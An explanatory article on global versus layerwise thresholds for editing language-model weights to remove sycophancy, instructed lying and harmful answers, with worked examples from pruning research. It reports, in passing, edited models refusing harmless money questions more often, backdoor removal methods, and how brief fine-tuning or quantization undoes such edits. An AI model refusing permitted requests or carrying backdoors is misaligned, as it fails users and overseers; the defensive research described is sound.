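# Global versus layerwise thresholds when editing weights to remove unwanted behavior

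## What a threshold decides when a network is edited

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Weight editing changes some of these weights directly after training to alter what the network does. It can be used to remove an unwanted behavior from a language model, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The editor scores each weight, or each larger part of the network, by its estimated role in the behavior, then changes those that score above a threshold. A global threshold applies to the whole network, while layerwise thresholds are set separately for each layer, one of the stages through which the input passes. With the same scores, the two methods can edit quite different places in the network, and where an edit falls may affect what else it breaks or how long it lasts.

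### Weights, layers and the residual stream

According to *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), around 99% of a large language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, even without counting the matrices at the very start and end of the network. A matrix W takes a list of inputs x and returns a list of outputs y = Wx. The weight W_ij, in row i and column j, multiplies input j and adds the result to output i, so each row holds all the weights that feed one output.

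Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as an embedding step, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, followed by a series of blocks and an output step. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each token separately. From here on, a layer means one whole block, including all the matrices in both parts. Pruning papers often call a single matrix a layer, so what one paper calls a cutoff "per layer" another may call a cutoff per matrix.

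The blocks are connected through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each attention or MLP part takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything added so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. Deleting a weight in layer 5 therefore changes what layer 5 adds to the stream, which changes the input to every later layer. A behavior may also start in one layer and become visible only several layers later.

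### From scores to an edit

Editing a network this way takes four steps: score its parts, decide which scores to rank together, set a threshold, and change the parts that score above it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied these steps to factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user seems to hold another. They edited two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected a target set of 512 examples in which it had yielded to a user's wrong suggestion or unexplained doubt. They also built a preservation set of neutral factual questions and ordinary instructions, on which the model's answers should not change.

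Shapira and colleagues' target score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss ℓ would change if a weight w were set to zero. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the recorded response. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is the slope of the loss as w changes, and extending that slope in a straight line to w = 0 gives a predicted change of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 therefore scores 0.6, and deleting it should make the sycophantic answer less likely. On the preservation set, they averaged the size of the predicted change and ignored its sign, because a change in either direction is unwelcome there. They then protected the small fraction of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores. Of the remaining weights across the model, they set the 1,000 with the highest target scores to zero. That is about one eligible weight in ten million, and fewer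 weights than there are in a single row of one matrix.

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead set a separate threshold for each matrix. They wanted models to lie less often when instructed to lie. They scored each weight without gradients, multiplying its size by a weighted difference in its input's activity between prompts that ask for false answers and prompts that ask for true ones. They then multiplied the top 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α, choosing α for each model on validation questions. An α of −0.5 halves a weight, −1 deletes it, and −1.25 reverses its sign and leaves it at a quarter of its original size.

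A threshold that selects a fixed share of each matrix's weights must fill that share even when few weights score as relevant to the unwanted behavior. In a matrix where fewer than 4% of the weights had a positive score, the method filled the rest of the share with weights that scored zero or below. Editing the positive-score weights alone worked as well as editing the full selection, and many of the extra weights were close to zero anyway. With a different kind of score or a stronger change, the extra weights could do harm.

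### Comparison groups

The question of which scores to rank together comes from pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller with little loss of accuracy. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces the practice back to 1988. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and found that nearly all the methods derive from one procedure: train the network, score its parts, remove some based on the scores, then train a little more, often repeating the removal and retraining several times.

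Pruning removes the weights that score lowest, while behavior removal targets those that score highest. The simplest pruning rule, which Cheng and colleagues write as a formula, keeps a weight if its absolute value is at least a and removes it otherwise, on the assumption that small weights matter least. Behavior removal scores weights by how much they matter to the unwanted behavior and selects those above the cutoff. In both cases, the cutoff can be applied within each layer (local) or across the whole network (global), whichever score is used. Hubens's (2022) pruning library, *FasterAI*, has separate settings for the unit to remove, the score, the schedule and the scope, so a user can switch from local to global by changing only the scope.

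Sun and colleagues call the set of weights that a method ranks against each other a comparison group. Suppose a method removes half of all weights. If the comparison group is a row, it removes half of every row, and so half the inputs to every output. If the group is a matrix, it removes half of each matrix, but some rows may lose more than others. If the group is a layer, each layer loses half, but its attention and MLP matrices may lose different shares. If the group is the whole network, only the network's total is fixed at half. The groups are nested, so removing an equal share of every row also removes an equal share of every matrix and layer, but the reverse does not hold. Sun and colleagues group by row when they use their Wanda score, which is the absolute weight times the norm of the input activation it multiplies.

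*N:M sparsity*, which suits certain graphics chips, uses groups smaller than a row and allows at most N nonzero weights in every M neighboring weights. *Vanishing Contributions* (2025), a paper on compression, lists it as the third way to apply scores, alongside global and layer-wise pruning. It has little use in behavior removal, where the editor changes few weights and isn't trying to make the network faster.

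A layerwise threshold, which here can mean one cutoff per layer or one per matrix, does not have to remove the same share of weights from each. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) describes cutoffs that depend on the distribution of weights in each layer. *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning* (See, Luong and Manning, 2016) compares such a rule with two others on a translation network whose weights are sorted into classes by function and level. The "class-blind" scheme uses a global threshold, and the "class-uniform" scheme removes the same percentage from every class. The "class-distribution" scheme sets the cutoff for each class at λ times the standard deviation of its weights, with a single λ for all classes, chosen so that the total removed matches the desired percentage.

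Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, applied a related rule to backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input sets off. They worked on image networks and scored each channel, one of the outputs of a layer, by how strongly it can react to a change in its input. Then they removed every channel whose score exceeded

$$t_l = \mu_l + u\, s_l ,$$

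where μ_l is the mean score in layer l, s_l is the standard deviation of the scores in that layer, and u is the one number the user picks. With u fixed, the number of edits is open, both in each layer and in total. A layer without outliers loses nothing.

### One set of scores, three different edits

Under a global threshold t, the share of layer l that the editor changes is the fraction of that layer's scores above t:

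$$f_l(t) = \frac{\text{number of scores in layer } l \text{ above } t}{\text{number of scores in layer } l} .$$

A global threshold applies the same cutoff t to every layer, so the share of weights it selects in layer l, f_l(t), depends on that layer's scores. Lowering t raises these shares at different rates across layers. To select the same fraction p of weights in every layer, the editor instead finds a cutoff t_l for each layer such that f_l(t_l) = p, so the cutoffs vary.

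For example, an editor might want to remove the highest-scoring weights from a network with two layers and four scored weights in each. Layer A has the scores 9, 8, 7 and 1, and layer B has 3, 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Rule | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | Edited in A | Edited in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold, four edits | between 2 and 3 | the same | 9, 8, 7 | 3 |
| Equal shares, half of each layer | between 7 and 8 | between 1 and 2 | 9, 8 | 3, 2 |
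| Layer mean plus one standard deviation | 9.36 | 2.59 | none | 3 |

With the global threshold at 2.5, f is 3/4 in layer A and 1/4 in layer B. The edit stays entirely in layer A until the threshold drops below 3, so an editor limited to three changes would never touch layer B. Taking the top four of all eight scores gives a total of 27, the highest possible for any four of these weights. Taking two from each layer gives 22, because it leaves out the 7 in layer A and includes the 2 in layer B. If the scores are first-order estimates, and if such estimates add up, the global threshold gives a larger predicted effect for the same number of edits. This argument requires a 7 in layer A and a 2 in layer B to be amounts of the same thing, which can't be taken for granted.

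The last rule removes none of the high scores, all of which are in layer A, because it measures how far a score stands out from its own layer. Most scores in layer A are high, which raises the mean to 6.25, and the lone 1 raises the standard deviation to 3.11, so the cutoff is above even the 9. Layer B has a mean of about 1.63 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so its 3 is an outlier, though it would not stand out in layer A. The rule suits a behavior that depends on a few unusual parts of an otherwise ordinary layer, which is how Zheng and colleagues picture a backdoor. If most of a layer takes part in the behavior, the rule can miss that layer.

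### When a layer "carries" an edit

People who compare thresholds often say that the edit falls mostly on the middle layers, or on a single layer such as layer 12. This claim has at least three possible meanings, which can conflict.

The plainest is the layer's share of the changed weights. In the global edit above, layer A has three of the four, or 75%.

Another is the layer's share of the size of the change. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Deleting a weight changes it by its full size, and a small weight with a steep gradient can have a high first-order score. Suppose the three weights in layer A are each 0.1 in size, with gradients of 90, 80 and 70, and the one in layer B is 0.5, with a gradient of 6. The scores are still 9, 8, 7 and 3. But layer A now contributes 0.03 to the squared norm and layer B contributes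 0.25, so layer B accounts for almost 90% of the edit by this measure. The difference matters because earlier studies, cited in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), link large Frobenius norms to weaker generalization, and very large updates to the collapse of the edited model.

The last meaning is the layer's share of the causal effect on behavior, which can be found only by intervening on the model, not by counting or measuring its weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for instruction following, using a base model and a version of it that further training had made better at the task. They copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the trained version into the base model, kept the input the same, and recorded how much of the gap between the two models closed. They measured the gap on an internal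 direction associated with following instructions, as a stand-in for the text the model writes. One reason they swapped weights was that a module can look important from its activations when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. This mistake is easy to make because every layer adds to the residual stream.

The same kind of swap can test an edit in two ways. One test restores the original weights of a single layer and measures how much of the unwanted behavior returns. The other applies the edit in that layer alone and measures how much of the behavior disappears. The tests can give different results when the edits in layers A and B are each enough to stop the behavior. Restoring either layer while the other stays edited brings nothing back, so the restored layer appears to have no effect, even though editing that layer alone would remove the behavior entirely. A layer's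 causal share, given as a percentage, therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### Side effects, robustness and matched budgets

Shapira and colleagues found a side effect, a change in behavior the editor did not intend, that standard benchmarks did not reveal. Their edited models were less sycophantic and did about as well as before on reading, factual knowledge and code. But they were also less willing to accept a correction from an expert, a reference work or a tool, even when their first answer was wrong. The preservation set had no examples of that kind, so the selection did not protect this ability. Side effects can also appear in behavior closely related to the target. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted weights behind harmful answers and found that the models refused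 harmless questions about money more often.

Robustness is how well the removal survives new prompts, further training, and compression of the model. The reduction in sycophancy carried over to unseen questions and to phrasings very different from those in the target set. The edit by Orgad and colleagues held up less well under further training, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the behavior back. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that compressing a model by exporting its weights at lower numerical precision can erase small changes, which puts gentle edits at risk.

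Any of these outcomes may depend on the size of an edit as well as its placement, so a fair comparison of thresholds needs matched budgets, meaning the same total edit size, measured in weights changed or in norm. A score ranks the candidates but doesn't determine how many to select, as *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes in a study of pruning and editing a small model. Correctness fell with the largest set of deletions in that study, but the paper does not infer a general limit, because sets of different sizes also differed in which neurons they contained and how those neurons were spread over the layers. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) similarly treats results from other studies as context only, because they used other edit spaces and budgets. Pruning research has also lacked fair comparisons for decades. Blalock and colleagues found that a quarter of the papers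 they reviewed compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one.

In the two-layer example, the mean-plus-deviation rule changed one weight and the other two rules changed four each, so a test of the three edits would mostly compare changing one weight with changing four. If u drops from 1 to 0.3, the mean-plus-deviation cutoffs fall to about 7.18 and 1.91. That rule then selects 9, 8, 3 and 2, the same weights as equal shares, so the apparent difference between those two rules disappears.

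Controls can hide the effect of allocation, which is how the edits are divided among the layers. Shapira and colleagues compared their edit with a random one of the same number of weights, drawn from the same matrices and similar in magnitude. This is a strict test of whether their scores find the right weights inside each matrix, but it can't show whether the edits were divided well among the matrices, because both edits have the same division. A test of the threshold itself would keep the scores and the budget fixed and vary only the group of weights within which scores are compared.

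Even then, someone must decide which measure of edit size to match, because two edits can change the same number of weights and have very different norms, as the weights of 0.1 and 0.5 showed. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that edit other models' weights, sets limits on the budget and disqualifies edits that exceed them. It then scores gain on the task, collateral damage and the size of the edit as separate terms. A 10% drop on the collateral tests lowers the overall score by a fifth.

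When the goal is to remove a behavior, it is often more useful to compare the damage from each edit after strengthening them all until the behavior has fallen to the same level. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* comes close to this. It records whether a run reaches the target level with all its damage checks passed, damages a neighboring ability first, or never reaches the target. It also varies the number and placement of the edited layers, but the policies differ in effective dose and in which MLP parts are trained, so a better result for one policy cannot be attributed to placement alone.

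## When scores from different layers can be compared

The global threshold's higher total in the two-layer example is an advantage only if scores from the two layers measure the same thing. Weight magnitudes are a poor basis for comparison across layers, and first-order scores are a better one. But even good scores omit effects that can justify a separate cutoff for each layer.

### The argument for a single cutoff

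Suppose an editor may delete k weights and wants to raise the loss on the target set as much as possible, so that the unwanted responses become less likely. If each weight's score is exactly the rise in loss from deleting it, and deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of their scores, then the best choice is the k weights with the highest scores in the whole network. If a set leaves out a weight that scores higher than one it contains, swapping the two raises the total, so that set was not the best.

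A layer quota, such as "two from each layer", can't beat a global threshold because it only restricts which sets can be chosen. The two do equally well if the k highest scores happen to meet the quota. Otherwise, apart from tied scores, the quota does worse.

Pruning applies the same argument in reverse, removing the k weights whose removal would do the least harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing up to 99% of a language model's weights, calls a single threshold the most faithful solution in principle. It also explains that most pruning of large language models goes layer by layer because the popular methods measure the error a deletion causes in the output of its own layer, which gives no way to compare errors across layers. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates how much a deletion would raise the final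 loss, so it can rank weights across the whole network.

The argument requires that scores be accurate, additive, and in the same units in every layer, and that an edit do no more collateral harm in one layer than in another. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

Magnitude fails on units. Take two matrices that act one after the other with nothing nonlinear in between. Multiply the first by a positive number c and divide the second by c:

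$$\left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_2\right)\left(cW_1\right)x = W_2W_1x .$$

Some pairs of weight matrices can be rescaled, one by c and the other by 1/c, without changing the network's output for any input. With c = 10, a weight of 0.2 in the first matrix becomes 2, and a weight of 0.5 in the second becomes 0.05. A global magnitude ranking puts the second weight above the first in the original network and below it in the rescaled copy, although the two networks do the same thing. Each attention head in a transformer has such a pair, in which one matrix produces the values that the head moves between tokens and the other writes the result to the residual stream.

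The first-order score survives this change. If w′ = cw, then moving w′ by a small amount moves w by only 1/c of that amount, so the slope of the loss shrinks by the same factor that the weight grew:

$$w'\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w'} = cw\cdot\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

The same rescaling works through a ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects pruning. When the researchers randomly rescaled the neurons of a trained image network before pruning by magnitude, different weights were selected and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own score adds up the products of weights along every path through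 a given weight, and it selects the same weights however the neurons are scaled. Without the rescaling, the two scores led to equal accuracy, so magnitude had worked only because ordinary training happened to leave the network at a suitable scale. The paper lists scores based on the loss as invariant to rescaling in theory but not in practice.

Layerwise thresholds don't fully solve the problem. Each ReLU neuron can have its own scaling factor, which multiplies one row of the first matrix and divides the matching column of the second. Because these factors can differ between neurons, a magnitude ranking across a whole matrix is also arbitrary. In the first matrix, only rankings within a row are unaffected. The Wanda score stays the same in the second matrix, because each weight shrinks by the same factor by which its input activation grows. In the first matrix, Wanda scores still have to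 be compared within rows, as in the original method.

Scores for whole neurons raise the same issue. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that if neurons are scored by the variance of their activation, rescaling can put them in almost any order. Multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the neuron's outgoing weights fixes this, because a neuron's effect on later parts of the network depends on those weights as well as on its activity.

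It is less clear from the algebra how much this matters in trained networks. Gong, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Controllable Post-training Sparsity*, reject comparisons of magnitude across layers because weight norms differ hugely between them. By contrast, Qian and Klabjan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning*, argue informally that global and layerwise magnitude pruning differ by no more than a constant factor. They treat the small weights as balls that fall at random into bins, which represent the layers, so each layer receives a broadly similar number.

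Their argument works better for pruning than it would for behavior removal. In a network that Qian and Klabjan trained, the weights had a variance of 0.0035 in the second matrix and 0.0016 in the fifth, both 1,024 by 1,024. If the weights follow normal distributions around zero, removing every weight smaller than 0.01 in magnitude takes about 13% of the second matrix and 20% of the fifth, which is a tolerable difference. But selecting every weight larger than 0.2 in magnitude takes about 760 from the second matrix and, on average, fewer than one from the fifth. Behavior removal picks from the top of the distribution, where a modest difference in scale can put nearly the whole edit in one matrix.

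Jang and colleagues tested units more directly, on a language model with 125 million weights. They kept the pruning and retraining procedure the same and changed only the score and the comparison group. The table gives the perplexity after they removed 90% of the weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Score | WikiText-2, layerwise | WikiText-2, global | C4, layerwise | C4, global |
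|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 47.62 | 54.79 | 42.28 | 46.43 |
| First-order | 56.32 | 54.30 | 48.07 | 45.50 |
| Second-order | 44.49 | 43.84 | 41.23 | 39.15 |

Using a global threshold worsened results for the magnitude score and improved them for both scores that estimate a change in loss. With magnitude, the global threshold removed nearly all the weights from some attention matrices, even at 70% sparsity, and left others fairly dense. These results fit the rescaling argument well, but they come from one small model, and the second-order score improved only slightly on WikiText-2. The first-order score also improved with a global threshold but still did worse than layerwise magnitude, so a score that is comparable across layers is not necessarily a good one.

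### The conservation law

In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied first-order scores of the form w · ∂R/∂w, where R is the loss or any other single number computed from the network's output. They proved that, for a neuron with a ReLU or similar activation function, the scores of the incoming weights have the same sum as the scores of the outgoing weights. This equality affects where a global threshold falls.

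A ReLU neuron's incoming scores and outgoing scores have the same sum. Suppose the neuron receives total input z and produces activation a. Each incoming weight contributes one term of z, so the incoming scores add up to z · ∂R/∂z. Each outgoing weight multiplies a, so the outgoing scores add up to a · ∂R/∂a. Because a ReLU's output is its slope times its input, the two sums are equal by the chain rule. The rescaling symmetry gives the same result more quickly. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c leaves R unchanged, so the derivative of R with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, that derivative is the incoming sum minus the outgoing sum.

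Going from neuron to neuron, the law extends to the whole of a simple feedforward network without biases. Every matrix W_l has the same total:

$$\sum_{w \in W_l} w\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial w} = C, \qquad \text{so the average score in } W_l \text{ is } \frac{C}{N_l},$$

where N_l is the number of weights in the matrix. If one matrix has 10,000 weights and another has a million, the average score is 100 times higher in the small one. Pruning by a global threshold therefore takes most from the largest matrices, which can lose every weight they have. An editor who removes the highest scores should expect the opposite tilt, toward small matrices.

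That tilt may be justified, because each weight in a narrow part of the network handles more of the signal on average, so deleting it may matter more. The law also concerns sums of signed scores. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, and the sum doesn't determine how high the top few scores are. But Tanaka and colleagues checked some related scores on an image network, including one that uses absolute values, and the averages of those scores also fell in proportion to matrix size.

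The exact law does not hold in networks with normalization. Batch normalization, common in image networks, subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the neuron's incoming weights by the same number then has no effect on the output. By the same derivative argument, the incoming scores must sum to zero, whatever the outgoing scores sum to. Tanaka and colleagues still found that average scores were inversely related to layer size in a network with batch normalization, so this relation can persist even when the exact law fails.

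Transformers usually normalize the residual stream just before each attention or MLP block. Scaling the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by the same factor therefore doesn't change the model's predictions, as long as the model doesn't reuse its embedding matrix at the output. The first-order scores of all those weights then sum to zero, but the scores within a single layer need not.

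Residual connections are a separate obstacle because they carry information past the matrices of a transformer block. The network-wide law applies to a set of weights that every path from input to output has to cross, and one block's matrices are not such a set. Two blocks can therefore have different totals, and the C/N_l formula doesn't apply. The law still holds in places inside a block. For example, the value and output matrices of an attention head have equal sums because the rescaling that links them still works.

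The tendency of training to balance layers gives little reason to trust a comparison of magnitudes between transformer blocks. Tanaka and colleagues show that under gradient descent with very small steps, the squared norm of a matrix changes at a rate set by the sum of its first-order scores. In a simple network those sums are equal, so the squared norms rise or fall together and the differences between them are conserved. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) looked for such conserved quantities in modern architectures. A residual block keeps the ones it would have without its skip connection. But they proved that in residual convolutional networks, no conserved quantity links consecutive linear layers on either side of a block boundary. They also studied a simplified form of Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and found no conserved quantities in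 two-layer linear networks or attention layers except in a trivial one-dimensional case.

### Curvature and interactions

First-order scores extend the slope of the loss in a straight line, and the loss is curved. If S is the set of deleted weights, g_i the gradient for weight i, and H_ij the rate at which that gradient changes as weight j changes, a better estimate of the change in loss is

$$\Delta\ell \approx -\sum_{i\in S} g_iw_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}H_{ii}w_i^2 + \sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}}H_{ij}w_iw_j .$$

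The first-order score contains only the gradient terms. Removing the earlier weight of 0.2, which had a gradient of −3 and a score of 0.6, would raise the loss by about 0.2 if H_ii were −20 and by about 1.0 if H_ii were 20. If curvature tends to differ between layers, weights with equal first-order scores may affect the loss differently, even though the scores have the same units.

In pruning, the second-order term that a first-order score omits can matter more than the first-order term. A trained network is near a minimum of its training loss, where gradients are close to zero. Jang and colleagues therefore drop the gradient term and score each weight by ½H_ii w_i², estimating H_ii from squared gradients that the training algorithm already records. The small gradients probably explain why their first-order scores did so poorly. In behavior removal, there is no particular reason to expect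 the network to be at a minimum on examples chosen for an unwanted behavior, so the gradient should be more informative. A preservation set of ordinary text looks more like the training data, so a first-order estimate of side effects is harder to trust.

Adding scores can also mispredict the effect of deleting weights in different layers, because the weights interact. Suppose a network's output is uv + pq, where u and p are weights in layer 1 and v and q are weights in layer 2. Let u = 2, v = 3, p = 1 and q = 5, so the output is 6 + 5 = 11. The editor may delete two weights and wants to reduce the output as much as possible. Each weight's score is the reduction from deleting it alone, which is 6 for u and v and 5 for p and q. A global threshold selects u and v, for a predicted reduction of 12. The actual reduction is 6, because deleting either u or v already removes the uv term. Deleting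 u and q would have reduced the output by 11, to zero.

A quota of one deletion per layer doesn't solve this, because the same scores still select u and v. Recomputing the scores after each deletion does solve it, because once u is deleted, the gradient for v is zero, and so is its score. Gonon and colleagues note that, for this reason, loss-based scores should in principle be recomputed after every deletion.

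Measuring the effect of removing each weight is rarely practical, and searching over sets of weights is infeasible. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues count about 10^37,628,749 possible deletion patterns for a model with 125 million weights. They remove weights in several rounds and update their estimates between rounds. Within each round, they choose what to remove as if the effects of removing weights were independent, and their curvature estimate omits interactions between different weight matrices. Even a carefully built global threshold can therefore rest on a sum that leaves out interactions between layers.

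### When each layer should have its own cutoff

So far the only goal has been to change the loss on the target set. An editor also cares about side effects, and these can depend on how many edits fall in the same layer. Let n_l be the number of edits in layer l and D_l(n_l) the harm they do to behavior that should stay intact. With s_i as the target score and λ as the weight the editor puts on side effects, the problem is to choose k weights that maximize

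$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-\lambda\sum_l D_l(n_l).$$

Adding one more weight from layer l gains s_i and costs about λD′_l(n_l), where D′_l is the marginal side effect, the extra harm from one more edit. It also uses up a place in the budget that a weight from another layer could have had. Call the value of that place μ. It is the same for every layer, because all layers draw on one budget. If the marginal side effect never falls as edits accumulate, the editor should include a weight when its score exceeds

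$$t_l = \mu + \lambda D'_l(n_l).$$

The best cutoff for a layer is a common constant plus the layer's marginal side effect. A global threshold is right if each edit does the same extra harm in every layer. If each edit does a fixed amount more harm in some layers, those layers need a cutoff that is higher by that amount. If harm within a layer grows faster than linearly, the cutoff rises as edits accumulate there, which spreads the edits across more layers.

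In the two-layer example, suppose the budget is three edits, λ is 1, and n edits in either layer do harm of 1.5n². The global threshold selects the edits with scores 9, 8 and 7, all from layer A, for a gain of 24 and harm of 13.5. Replacing the 7 with the 3 from layer B lowers the gain to 20 and the harm to 7.5, so the net result improves from 10.5 to 12.5. This happens because the third edit in layer A adds 7.5 to the harm and only 7 to the gain, while the first edit in layer B adds 1.5 to the harm and 3 to the gain.

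Interaction terms make this kind of growth plausible. A layer with n deletions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of deletions. If the deletions in most pairs make each other's damage worse, harm grows roughly with the square of n. If they mostly offset each other, harm grows more slowly than n, and concentrating the edit may be better. The derivation doesn't establish which case holds in a given model. It also assumes that the harm in one layer doesn't depend on edits elsewhere. If it does, the editor has to measure marginal harm with the rest of the edit in place.

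Equal shares fit the formula only in special cases, such as when every layer tolerates edits without damage up to the same fixed fraction and then suddenly fails. Gong and colleagues similarly describe performance in pruning falling steeply once the share removed exceeds what the most sensitive layer can tolerate, but they treat this tolerance as varying between layers. Their method fixes only the total share and learns a separate magnitude cutoff for each layer by minimizing the difference between the outputs of the pruned and original networks. This is closer to the marginal rule than a quota is, because the cutoffs depend on measured damage.

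### Putting scores on a common scale

When raw scores from different layers aren't comparable, the usual remedy is to normalize them and then apply one cutoff to the results. Its effect depends on the normalization, and some of these procedures are equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each layer, even though the cutoff looks global.

Zheng and colleagues used a single cutoff u on z-scores against backdoors. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above its layer's mean, so multiplying all of a layer's scores by ten doesn't change its z-scores. Using z-scores therefore removes arbitrary differences in units between layers, but it also removes real differences in how much layers contribute to the behavior, even if one layer's scores are ten times higher because it does ten times more to produce it. If the scores in every layer follow a normal distribution, a cutoff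 of u = 2 selects about 2.3% of each layer, whatever the means and spreads. The share selected varies between layers only when their distributions have different shapes.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-Adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-Based Pruning*, designed a normalization called LAMP for weight magnitudes. It sorts the weights of a matrix from smallest to largest and divides each squared weight by the sum of its own square and all the later ones:

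$$\text{LAMP}(u) = \frac{W[u]^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}W[v]^2}.$$

For weights of 1, 2 and 3, the LAMP scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 1. Weights of 10, 20 and 30 have the same scores because the common factor cancels. Within a matrix, a larger weight always has a higher score, so a global cutoff on LAMP scores removes the smallest weights of each matrix, as layerwise magnitude pruning would, but the scores determine how many weights each matrix loses.

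LAMP has a better justification than the z-score. In a plain ReLU network, pruning one matrix from W to W̃ can change the output, for inputs of at most unit length, by no more than

$$\frac{\lVert W-\widetilde W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F ,$$

where the norms are Frobenius norms and the product runs over all the matrices. The product is the same whichever matrix the editor prunes, so only the relative change in that matrix affects the ranking. LAMP applies this to one weight at a time, on the assumption that all smaller weights in the matrix are already gone. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than with other ways of dividing the cuts, but the bound concerns the worst case, and its simple product form doesn't carry over directly to a network with a residual stream.

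The formula also doesn't transfer well to behavior removal. The largest weight in every matrix has a score of 1, so an editor who removed the highest LAMP scores would start with one weight from each matrix, regardless of its role. If the sum runs over the smaller weights instead, the smallest weight gets a score of 1 and the scores no longer preserve the order of weights within a matrix.

The ratio of target score to preservation score is more natural for comparing weights across layers, because any factor that inflates both scores in a layer equally cancels. Let s_i be the reduction in unwanted behavior from deleting weight i, and p_i the side effect. Suppose the editor has a limit on total side effects but none on the number of edits. If both effects add across weights, the best rule is to delete weights in descending order of s_i/p_i until the limit is reached, with a possible adjustment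 for the last one. A single global cutoff on the ratio selects these weights.

When the number of edits is limited, ranking by the ratio can select weights whose deletion achieves almost nothing. A weight with a target score of 0.001 and a preservation score of 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so it ranks above a weight with scores of 0.6 and 0.01, whose ratio is 60. Sampling error also distorts very small preservation scores the most. Subtracting is safer here, and the rule s_i − λp_i > μ is the marginal-cost rule with a separate side effect for each weight. But subtraction requires both scores to be in comparable units across layers, which the ratio does not.

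Percentile ranks discard units altogether. Suppose a matrix has n weights with no tied scores. Give the lowest score rank 1 and the highest rank n, and divide each rank by n. Now apply one cutoff τ, between 0 and 1, to every matrix in the network. A weight of rank r passes if r/n > τ, that is, if r > τn. The ranks that fail are the whole numbers from 1 up to τn, and there are ⌊τn⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. The share that passes is therefore

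$$\frac{n-\lfloor \tau n\rfloor}{n}, \qquad\text{which satisfies}\qquad 1-\tau \;\le\; \frac{n-\lfloor \tau n\rfloor}{n} \;<\; 1-\tau+\frac{1}{n}.$$

A global cutoff τ on within-matrix percentile ranks removes a fraction 1 − τ of every matrix, give or take less than one weight, however large or small that matrix's scores are. With τ = 0.999, a matrix of 10,000 weights loses 10 and a matrix of a million loses 1,000, even if the behavior depends entirely on one of the two matrices. The cutoff is therefore a layerwise threshold with equal shares, and it can't identify which layers matter. In the two-layer example, with each layer treated as one matrix, a cutoff of 0.6 selects the scores 9 and 8 from layer A and 3 and 2 from layer B, just as the equal-share rule did.

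The proof applies to the ranks of a single score. Some editors may want to combine two scores, for instance by subtracting a weight's preservation rank from its target rank. These differences are all zero in a matrix where the two rankings agree, and range from nearly −1 to nearly 1 in a matrix where they are reversed. A global cutoff above zero selects nothing from the first matrix and may select many weights from the second. The share of weights selected again varies between matrices, but it depends on how much the two rankings disagree within each matrix, not on how much the matrix contributes to the behavior.

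## What pruning experiments found

In pruning experiments, whether a global or layerwise threshold works better depends on the network and the score used to rank weights. Global thresholds have usually done better in image networks, and they do better in language models when the score estimates a change in the final loss. With the Wanda score, though, a global threshold can severely damage a language model, while removing an equal share of weights from each layer barely harms it. Whether scores are comparable between layers explains much of this variation, but some results contradict that explanation.

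### Layer collapse and starvation

In image networks, a layer is usually a single matrix, and the standard comparison is between a global magnitude cutoff and removing the same share of weights from each layer. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the global cutoff usually gives higher accuracy in systematic comparisons at the same sparsity (the share of weights removed).

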